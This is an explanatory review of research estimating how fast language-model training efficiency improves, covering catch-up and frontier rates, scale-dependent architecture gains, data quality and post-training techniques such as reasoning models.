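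The researchers also measured progress among the models with the highest $b_m$ at each date, which are the most efficient models whatever their size. These improved by about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×, compared with 6× for the most capable models. This is consistent with efficiency improving faster below the frontier, although the ranges overlap almost completely. Adding distilled models to the data lowered the estimate for the most capable models slightly, from 6× to about 5×. This is not very surprising, because that estimate still follows only models that set new capability records, and few of those are likely to be distilled from a better model.

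They also tested the worry about tuning. Models scored about 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on benchmarks that they don't, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large. At the average $k$, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of training compute. Tuning of that size could distort a comparison between two models, but it couldn't by itself produce a trend of severalfold a year.

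### Ho's best guess and the developers' figures

Epoch AI published Ho's survey of these estimates in February 2026. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This guess includes gains from post-training and doesn't come from a formula. Ho cites the agreement between different methods, and also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. That implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

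His guess is higher than that case because most of the data don't cover post-training, where developers disclose almost nothing about compute. The only yearly rate he found for post-training alone was 3×, which Anthropic called an informal estimate and did not explain. Progress may also have sped up. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward, while training compute seems to have grown no faster. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test used to detect such accelerations gave false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data.

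Developers' own figures have been lower. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading developers regularly find small "compute multipliers", his term for compute-equivalent gains, of about 1.2×, sometimes find one of about 2×, and very occasionally one of about 10×. He recalled that a 2020 paper by his team had put the rate of algorithmic progress at 1.68× a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, and guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4×. He also told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and China, that costs fall by about 4× a year.

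Amodei used his estimate of 4× a year to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was no breakthrough. He estimated that the model was behind American models from a year earlier by about a factor of 2 in compute. A year of normal progress would cut the training cost by a factor of 4, and the lower quality would cut it by another factor of 2, so a cost 8 times lower than theirs would be on trend. If each innovation shifts the whole scaling curve, as he describes, catch-up progress and frontier progress would be equal. He also argued that developers spend the savings on training smarter models, so better efficiency doesn't reduce their spending. His figures are guesses, though he has access to private data, and he was writing to defend export controls on chips.

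Estimates of algorithmic progress often come out around 3× or 4× a year, but this agreement is weak evidence for any of them when they measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, compares three, expressed as halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They are Ho and colleagues' estimate for text prediction, Amodei's guess about training costs, and an estimate from a study of what it costs to run models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, but it draws this from a single 2024 study, so it isn't an independent estimate.

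### A newer estimate with both rates in one dataset

Few of these studies measure both kinds of progress on the same models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closest, with 809 non-reasoning models from October 2022 to March 2025 and one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression explains each model's score by its training compute, release period and developer, and treats the remainder as specific to the model. It uses the log-odds of the score $y$, $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, which suits a measure that can't exceed 100%.

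Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. At the same compute, models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, had log-odds 0.692 higher than those from the first period. So software that all developers shared had the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or 7.5. Spread evenly over the roughly 20 months between the periods' midpoints, this is about 3.5× a year.

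Over the same years, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. The best score in the data rose from 30%, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85%, by GPT-4.5, while the best model's training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Higher compute accounts for more than the entire improvement, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its size, date and developer would predict. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives frontier progress, that better software mostly lets smaller models match existing capabilities, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does.

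This is the clearest contrast available, but the numbers behind it are uncertain. The researchers' compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate of about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI lists for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, scaling would contribute about 2.2 to the rise in log-odds instead of 2.9. That is still more than any other factor contributes. The researchers got similar results without these outside estimates, but they had to drop the largest private models to do so.

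The estimate of shared progress is less reliable. The middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, has almost the same coefficient as the last one (0.702 against 0.692). At face value, these coefficients imply that shared software improved about 7-fold in about a year and then stopped, which is hard to believe. The result also changes with the sample. Applying the same formula to the researchers' separate regressions gives a gain of 2.2× for the major developers as a whole, 1.7× for the smaller half of their models and 51× for the larger half. Extra compute also helps those larger models less. So the data don't rule out fast software progress at the frontier, even though the full sample suggests it is slow.

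### The rate that applies when compute stops growing

Catch-up rates affect who gets access to a capability, and when. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, uses catch-up rates of 3× to 60× a year. Some proposals would have governments monitor any training run above a fixed amount of compute. A dangerous capability that first took $10^{26}$ FLOP would take $10^{23}$ after about six years at 3× a year, but after less than two years at 60×. These rates should include gains from distillation, because people who might misuse a capability can also distill existing models.

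Followers can catch up quickly without ever taking the lead. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Some developers of open-weight models spend far less on compute than their rivals, and catching up is easier when there is a leading model to copy.

A forecast of AI progress after compute stops growing depends on how much more capable the best model becomes each year on an unchanged training budget. On the Rosetta Stone scale, software adds about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 0.55 for software and compute together over the period of the data. If software kept adding 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute, the best models would improve at a little over half the recent pace. The researchers found that capability on their scale predicts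 METR's time horizons fairly well, and by their conversion the horizon would triple each year instead of growing more than sevenfold.

Using a catch-up rate in the same calculation gives a total that is too high. With $k$ at 0.168, efficiency gains of 60× a year would add 0.69 units, more than the best models gained from software and hardware combined, and hardware growth of 5× a year would add another 0.27. Lowering $k$ to the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12 reduces the total to 0.68, which is still above the average for the whole period and fits only the faster pace since April 2024. Scher's median of 16× is harder to exclude. With the average $k$, it implies a total of 0.74, close to that recent pace, so a frontier rate above 10× can't be ruled out for the last two years of the data.

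Even a correctly measured catch-up rate would be the wrong input, because small developers could keep reducing the compute they need to match a leading model that had stopped improving. The measured rate might stay at 20× for some years while the best available model got no better. Gains that extend the frontier have to work in the largest training runs. The Rosetta Stone estimate assumes that software adds the same amount of capability at every scale, but the researchers had too few models at widely different scales to test that assumption.

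## Experiments on gains that grow with training compute

Gundlach and colleagues directly tested whether software gains depend on scale. They ran side-by-side experiments on innovations from 2012 to 2023 to see how much of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain they could reproduce. With small models, they found less than a hundredfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to one change of architecture, whose advantage grows as developers use more compute.

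### Undoing one improvement at a time

They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than most commercial models. In each test they replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

Most components gave gains of less than 2×. The largest of these, 1.87×, came from normalising the network's internal signals before each processing step instead of after it. AdamW, now a standard optimiser, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word order, gave 1.44×, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave under 5%. The papers that introduced such innovations usually reported larger gains than these experiments or later comparisons found.

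The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the old components at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer compares all the tokens in a passage at once. The full set of changes from LSTM to modern Transformer increased efficiency 7.9×, compared with 21.7× if the individual gains had multiplied.

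Their explanation is that components are adapted to one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing the two engines in the modern car exaggerates how much engines have improved. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers therefore overestimates software progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other studies for gains they hadn't measured: 3× for better training text, 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these make about 76×. Ho and colleagues' figure is roughly 290 times larger.

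### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

To test whether scale could explain the shortfall, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same web text dataset, with 40 training tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. The largest runs used around $10^{17}$ FLOP.

In the curve fitted to each architecture, the loss above an irreducible level of 1.9 falls as a power of compute. The exponent is 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore reduces the loss above that level by about 19% for the modern Transformer but only 14% for the LSTM.

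Those exponents determine how the compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. Let the old method's exponent be $a$ and the new method's $b$:

$$L_{\text{old}} - E = A\,C^{-a}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} - E = B\,C^{-b}$$

By definition, the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$, so

$$A\,C^{-a} = B\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

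The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and it keeps growing with compute if $b$ is larger than $a$. With $a = 0.06$ and $b = 0.09$, for example, $f(C)$ grows as $C^{1/3}$, so 1,000 times more compute raises the gain tenfold. A 5× gain at $10^{19}$ FLOP would become 50× at $10^{22}$.

This formula gives the saving for a developer who wants to match an old model. For a developer who spends $C$ on the new method, the gain grows faster, as $C^{\,b/a-1}$. In the example this is $C^{1/2}$, so 1,000 times more compute raises the gain about 32-fold. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 1.9 and the gain by about 2.4.

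The modern and retro Transformers have nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so Gundlach and colleagues call the changes between them scale-invariant. The label is approximate, since if the difference is real, the modern version's advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.7 over five orders of magnitude of compute.

### Extrapolating to larger budgets

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they use as the compute budget for 2023. At that scale, they estimate a gain of 352× from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, another 3.7× from rebalancing model size and training data, and 2.6× from scale-invariant changes. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The paper's abstract still gives an earlier total of 6,930×, including in the version presented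 at ICML 2026.

The 3.7× is calculated by comparing two recipes for splitting compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, so that parameters grow as $C^{0.73}$ and training tokens as only $C^{0.27}$. The Chinchilla law of 2022 implies a much more even split, with exponents of about 0.45 and 0.55. Gundlach and colleagues put Kaplan's model sizes into the Chinchilla formula to get the loss, then calculated how much less compute a well-balanced run would need to reach it. By their formula, the compute needed under the two recipes differs by only about 1.2× at $10^{20}$ FLOP, but by 3.7× at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and roughly 45× at $10^{25}$. The gap over Kaplan's rule keeps growing as training runs get larger, but developers already got this gain when they changed their recipe, so it no longer improves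 new models.

The compute saved by using a Transformer instead of an LSTM depends on which model's training compute is held fixed. Putting the published exponents into the two formulas suggests that the 352× and 3.7× factors together apply to a developer who spends $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP on a Transformer. An LSTM would need roughly 1,300 times as much compute to match that model. A developer who only wanted to match an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP could use a Transformer with about 230 times less compute.

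The total of 3,360× is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Adding the rough figures for better text and tokenisation, which it omits, would close most of that gap. But the agreement should carry little weight, because the total depends heavily on where the extrapolation stops and on small differences in the exponents. Extending the same curves to $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about what GPT-4 used, would give a total more than ten times larger.

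Gundlach and colleagues tested the second problem by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. With each curve fixed to its measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With the curves not fixed to any measurement, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case. That conclusion is more robust than the estimate of the total, but it also depends on the Transformer's steeper slope continuing for five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

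The LSTM's exponent is the most doubtful measurement. Its statistical error is only about 0.001, but that doesn't account for the possibility that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did check some obvious alternatives. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at every size, and removing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could still narrow the gap, as happened with SGD. Researchers long considered SGD much worse for Transformers than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, until they found settings that made it nearly as good.

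Other evidence on the slope is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between pure Transformers and models that combined a Transformer with an LSTM.

### The choice of reference method

Suppose a developer trains a series of Transformers with the same method, each using more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the software in these models would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but by 0% a year compared with an ordinary Transformer. (The models in their example use mixture-of-experts, which they treat as a constant 2× gain.) The 63% is a real comparison with the LSTM, but it comes entirely from the developer's growing compute.

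This makes double counting easy. When the developer uses ten times more compute, the Transformer's remaining error falls by 19%. A forecaster can calculate this fall by applying the tenfold increase to the Transformer's scaling curve, or by applying the equivalent 24-fold increase in effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, to the LSTM's shallower curve. Applying the 24-fold increase to the Transformer's curve counts the steeper slope twice and wrongly predicts a 26% fall.

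*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, describes how gains that grow with compute could mislead studies of historical models. If compute grows every year and one innovation keeps widening its lead over an old method, researchers may mistake the gains from a few algorithms for a steady flow of new ones.

It is uncertain how much of the measured software progress comes from gains that grow with training compute, because gains since the Transformer may have been more evenly spread across scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* interprets the evidence as one very large gain from the Transformer, followed by perhaps another 10× since 2018 from changes to the core learning algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues likewise conclude that small models have improved much more slowly than the headline figures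 suggest. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20× over the decade, less than the 32× hardware gain that Moore's law would have delivered.

### Sanderson's classification

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar finding before Gundlach and colleagues. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which give most of their benefit in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They estimated gains from the original papers and concluded that the largest came from compute-dependent innovations: 20× to 50× for the Transformer, 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, and 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. They classed rotary encoding and layer normalisation, each worth about 1.7×, as compute-independent.

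Compute estimates for the original Transformer allow a loose check on Gundlach and colleagues' curves. The base model used $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and matched or beat earlier translation systems that used more than 20 times as much. The curves for the retro Transformer and the LSTM imply an advantage of roughly 90× at that compute, so they may overstate the gap. But the earlier systems weren't all LSTMs, and the task was different.

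Sanderson and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They counted how many steps a modified model needed to reach the loss of the unmodified one, so a gain below 1× means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the model | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
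|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues argue that these results support their classification because the compute-dependent changes hurt the small model and were nearly harmless in the larger one. But neither change beat the unmodified model on their measure, so the runs don't show a benefit that emerges with scale. The combined gain from the "compute-independent" changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend is real, the gains from these changes also depend on scale, but they shrink as models grow.

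Two of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the others. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention reached lower losses than the unmodified model (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542). By the study's definition, that should mean gains of at least 1×.

Critics objected, more basically, that testing multi-query attention on training efficiency reveals little about whether its real benefit grows with scale. The technique reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and its inventor never claimed that it would lower training loss. Its memory savings are also easy to predict for a large model without training one. The first version of the study tested no other compute-dependent innovation.

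The critics also pointed out that researchers first developed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in runs of about $10^{19}$ FLOP or less, tiny by current standards. A gain can therefore grow with scale and still be discoverable in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay about the Sanderson study by one of its researchers, had claimed that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 study of post-training gains, countered that researchers might extrapolate from smaller runs. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading developers now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outside researchers have.

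Gundlach and colleagues' results support the critics on this point, although they warn that scale-dependent innovations may look modest in small runs. They found the Transformer's steeper slope in three days with eight V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017. However, they already knew which comparison to make, and a 25% error in the gap between slopes changes their extrapolated total by about a factor of ten. Small experiments may therefore be enough to identify a promising architecture, but larger ones are still needed to learn how large its gains are.

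### Tests at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied innovations only up to 2023 and didn't train any mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use little compute per token, whereas a "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant 2× gain over dense models, based on earlier studies that often compared the two at only one scale.

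Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, directly tested whether gains grow with training compute at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, mostly with $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, after finding good settings for each architecture. At every compute budget, models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token did better, and their advantage over dense models grew with compute. The fitted formula implies that, for a model using about 3% of its experts for each token, each tenfold increase in compute raises this advantage by roughly a quarter.

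The formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP. To check it, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence that the gain can be well above 2×, but weaker evidence about how the gain changes with scale, because the check covers only one compute budget and the trend comes from the smaller runs.

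Forethought argues from such results that Gundlach and colleagues understate the importance of scale-dependent innovations. It also cites a study that estimated a 20× gain at only $10^{20}$ FLOP, so the size of the effect remains unsettled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that the gain stays constant as compute grows. Its worst-case limits on error have the same scaling exponents as those for dense models, if one counts only the parameters in use. The paper notes that specialised experts can do better in practice than such limits guarantee, so its result doesn't contradict the experiments.

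Gains from better optimisers show less sign of depending on scale. Muon is the main recent competitor to AdamW. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted scaling curves for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, and all three had exponents of about 0.05. Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW to reach the same loss, and the modified version needed 2.01 times less. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found almost the same slope for SGD and AdamW.

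Some results, however, suggest that gains do grow with training compute. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a steeper slope for Muon than for SGD in a model of about 100 million parameters, although the researchers increased only the training data and kept the model's size fixed. *NorMuon* (2025) introduces a variant whose saving over Muon grew from 6% at 124 million parameters to 15% at 350 million, though with only two sizes, the increase could be due to chance.

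*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the largest optimiser test in this section, which used about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models. Its results improved further with larger batches (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters), while AdamW's did not. Larger batches let developers spread a run over more chips, so this advantage may help most in very large runs. However, the experiment varied batch size, so it doesn't show how Muon's gain changes with total compute.

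All these studies measure gains mainly by pretraining loss, which may not predict how useful the final model is. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares 60-million-parameter models after further training on new datasets (fine-tuning). Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW with every amount of pretraining data. After fine-tuning, the Muon models were as good or better only up to a certain amount of pretraining data, and beyond it the AdamW models were better. This reversal occurred on all four datasets. The models were very small, but the result shows that a gain can be positive at every scale by one measure and change sign as scale grows by another.

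Forethought found no conclusive test of whether gains from reinforcement learning, the post-training method that rewards a model for solving problems correctly, grow with training compute. It suspects that the gains depend strongly on scale, because a model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off at lower performance. A clean experiment would be hard to design because several earlier stages of training would all need to be held constant, and because much of reinforcement learning's value may lie in how well models handle unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

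Even if most past gains depended on scale, future ones might not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding and illustrates it with an extreme example, in which capability is software quality $A$ times training compute $T$ as long as $T$ is larger than $A$, and better software adds nothing after that. If compute stopped growing, capability would rise to $T^2$ and then stall. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

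This is plausible for recent work, since leading developers have little reason to pursue an innovation that helps only small models. It explains the Transformer less well, because its inventors used modest amounts of compute and its scaling advantage became clear later. But researchers kept using and improving the Transformer partly because it scaled, so the surviving innovations may still overrepresent those that suit large training runs. Comparing those innovations side by side doesn't reveal how many good methods for fixed compute remain undiscovered.

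## Experiments on data quality and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure the benefit of better text. They took a rough figure of 3× for it from earlier studies. They measured performance by loss, or how well a model predicts a fixed sample of web text, and this measure would also miss much of the benefit. A model trained on textbooks may answer many more questions correctly than one trained on random web pages without being any better at predicting such pages. Some readers still took the results as evidence that data had made most of the difference. In the discussion of the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a co-author of the paper rejected that reading because the experiments measured loss, not performance on tasks.

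AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in an essay that forecasters call any progress that compute can't explain "algorithmic", and that most of it comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic maths, code and question-answering. Millidge compares this to coaching a student for an exam. Llama 2 may well be better at answering questions about obscure old forum posts, but nobody tests for that. He argues from experience, and suggests checking the claim by training an old recipe and a new one on both old and new data, with the same compute.

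### Old and new recipes on old and new text

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran much the same experiment in September 2026, for pretraining only. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text corpus. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, was drawn from much larger web scrapes with much more sophisticated filtering.

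They trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, varying model size at each budget to find the best split between parameters and data. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match an older one's score. The table shows the results at $10^{19}$ FLOP. The combined total for both changes comes from compounding their yearly figure.

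| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Newer text | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

On a logarithmic scale, better text accounts for about two thirds of the total of the two separate gains. Together, the two changes reduce the compute needed by 15×, less than the 44× expected if the gains multiplied. On these figures, a developer who already had the 2025 text would have saved only about another 1.25× by adopting the 2025 recipe. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The effects on test scores can add up even though the compute savings don't multiply, if scores drop more steeply at low compute.

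Oddly, The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, medical papers and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with the OLMES questions. The ranking of corpora therefore depends on the test. Patel and Han think the uncertainty about model recipes is larger than their error bars show, because they could tune only a few settings.

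Their joint rate of 1.57× a year is about half of Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 3×, though just inside that study's published interval. Patel and Han suggest several reasons for the difference. Their runs were too small to show gains that grow with scale or that matter mainly for long inputs. The recipe or corpus they chose for a given year may not have been the best available. They used the same tokeniser for every model and scored models on tests, whereas Ho and colleagues measured text prediction. They also left out synthetic data, expert-written data and all post-training.

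They think model research mainly made larger runs possible, by solving the instability and memory problems that tend to arise as models and chip clusters grow. They don't conclude that it mattered less than data work, because an experiment at $10^{19}$ FLOP can't measure the benefit of solving problems that appear only in much larger runs. If they are right, this is discouraging for progress on a fixed budget, since a method that mainly makes larger runs possible adds little once runs stop growing.

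Small runs may also fail to show ordinary efficiency gains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can almost disappear in carefully tuned runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Those runs use nearly 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

The gains from better text could also shrink at scale. A small model can't learn much, so the choice of its training text matters a lot. A large model can tolerate worse text, and it needs far more of it. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would use about 40 trillion tokens. DataComp-LM, a public benchmark for methods of selecting text, starts from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). A developer who kept only the best tenth of that pool, 24 trillion tokens, would have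 to train on the same text more than once, and Patel and Han say that many repetitions work worse than a larger corpus of lower average quality.

Data quality almost certainly matters when compute is fixed. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* lists a strong quality classifier, a model that scores documents, among the most influential contributors to results on DataComp-LM. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a quality term to the Chinchilla law and tested it by corrupting training data to different degrees. Cleaner data substantially reduced the model size, and so the compute, needed for a given loss. But moderate corruption did limited damage, which suggests that the last steps of cleaning help less than the first.

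### What the label "algorithmic progress" covers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further than Millidge in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and separates five kinds of change:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimisers.
- Methods that let models handle long inputs. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineering that fits training to particular chips and model sizes.
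- Better data, including expert-written examples, synthetic data and distillation.
- Changes that add abilities and don't translate well into efficiency, such as training models to reason, use tools or interpret images.

These would respond differently to a hardware slowdown. Engineering gains are limited because no chip can exceed its peak speed. One commenter collected figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, which achieved between 30% and 55% of peak speed with no clear upward trend. Engineers spent most of their effort in those years keeping utilisation from falling as clusters grew. If hardware stopped changing, they could get more out of a stable setup, and Byrnes guesses that this might give a one-time gain of another 3× even after the easy fixes.

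To check his account, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about \$73, compared with roughly \$43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. All but the hardware figure are guesses he chose to fit the total. Still, the data and algorithm figures together imply about 1.7× a year, close to what Patel and Han measured, and data has the larger share in both accounts.

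Commenters on the essay objected to separating data from algorithms at all. Better algorithms produce better synthetic data, and the program AlphaGo Zero generated its own training games by playing against itself, which few people would call progress in data. The two are also hard to separate in reinforcement learning for reasoning, because the method and its training problems are useless without each other. An experiment like Patel and Han's can separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the text in pretraining, but it would be much harder to run for post-training, where most of the recent change has happened.

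### Gains from post-training

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from post-training techniques using published results. Where possible, they looked for a larger model that lacked a technique and did worse than a smaller model that had it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. Most techniques had estimated gains between 5× and 30× on the relevant tests. The table gives some examples. It shows the one-time compute each technique requires as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the model with the technique as a multiple of the usual amount.

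| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, maths and questions about dates | About 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model choose | Over 26× on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200× |
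| Further training on carefully cleaned science and maths text | About 5× on science tests, over 67× on maths | About 10% | 1× |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | 1× |

A gain can be 3,900× on one skill and zero on others, so a single figure can be a poor summary. These techniques mostly improve particular skills, whereas more pretraining improves nearly everything somewhat. Davidson and colleagues measured each gain at the scale of the original experiment, and they noted that some techniques work only in sufficiently large models. They also couldn't say how large the combined gain would be. Most of the gains are one-off, since a developer whose models already reason step by step can't get that gain again.

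Reasoning models are the largest recent case. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating test scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. They assume OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute by this estimate. Across three maths and science tests and several pairs of models, most estimates fell between 1× and 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

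Part of that gain requires extra compute every time the model runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the training from the effect of thinking longer. The two contributed about equally, at roughly 3× each, which multiply to the total of about 10×. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to take the compute for that from other work.

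The estimates depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from. They also leave out other improvements in pretraining over the same period, so they may understate the gain. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests for which Ho and Berg had suitable pairs of models. It helped little with guessing where a photograph was taken, for example, or with writing fiction. Most published tests have answers that a computer can check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks, so the average gain across benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

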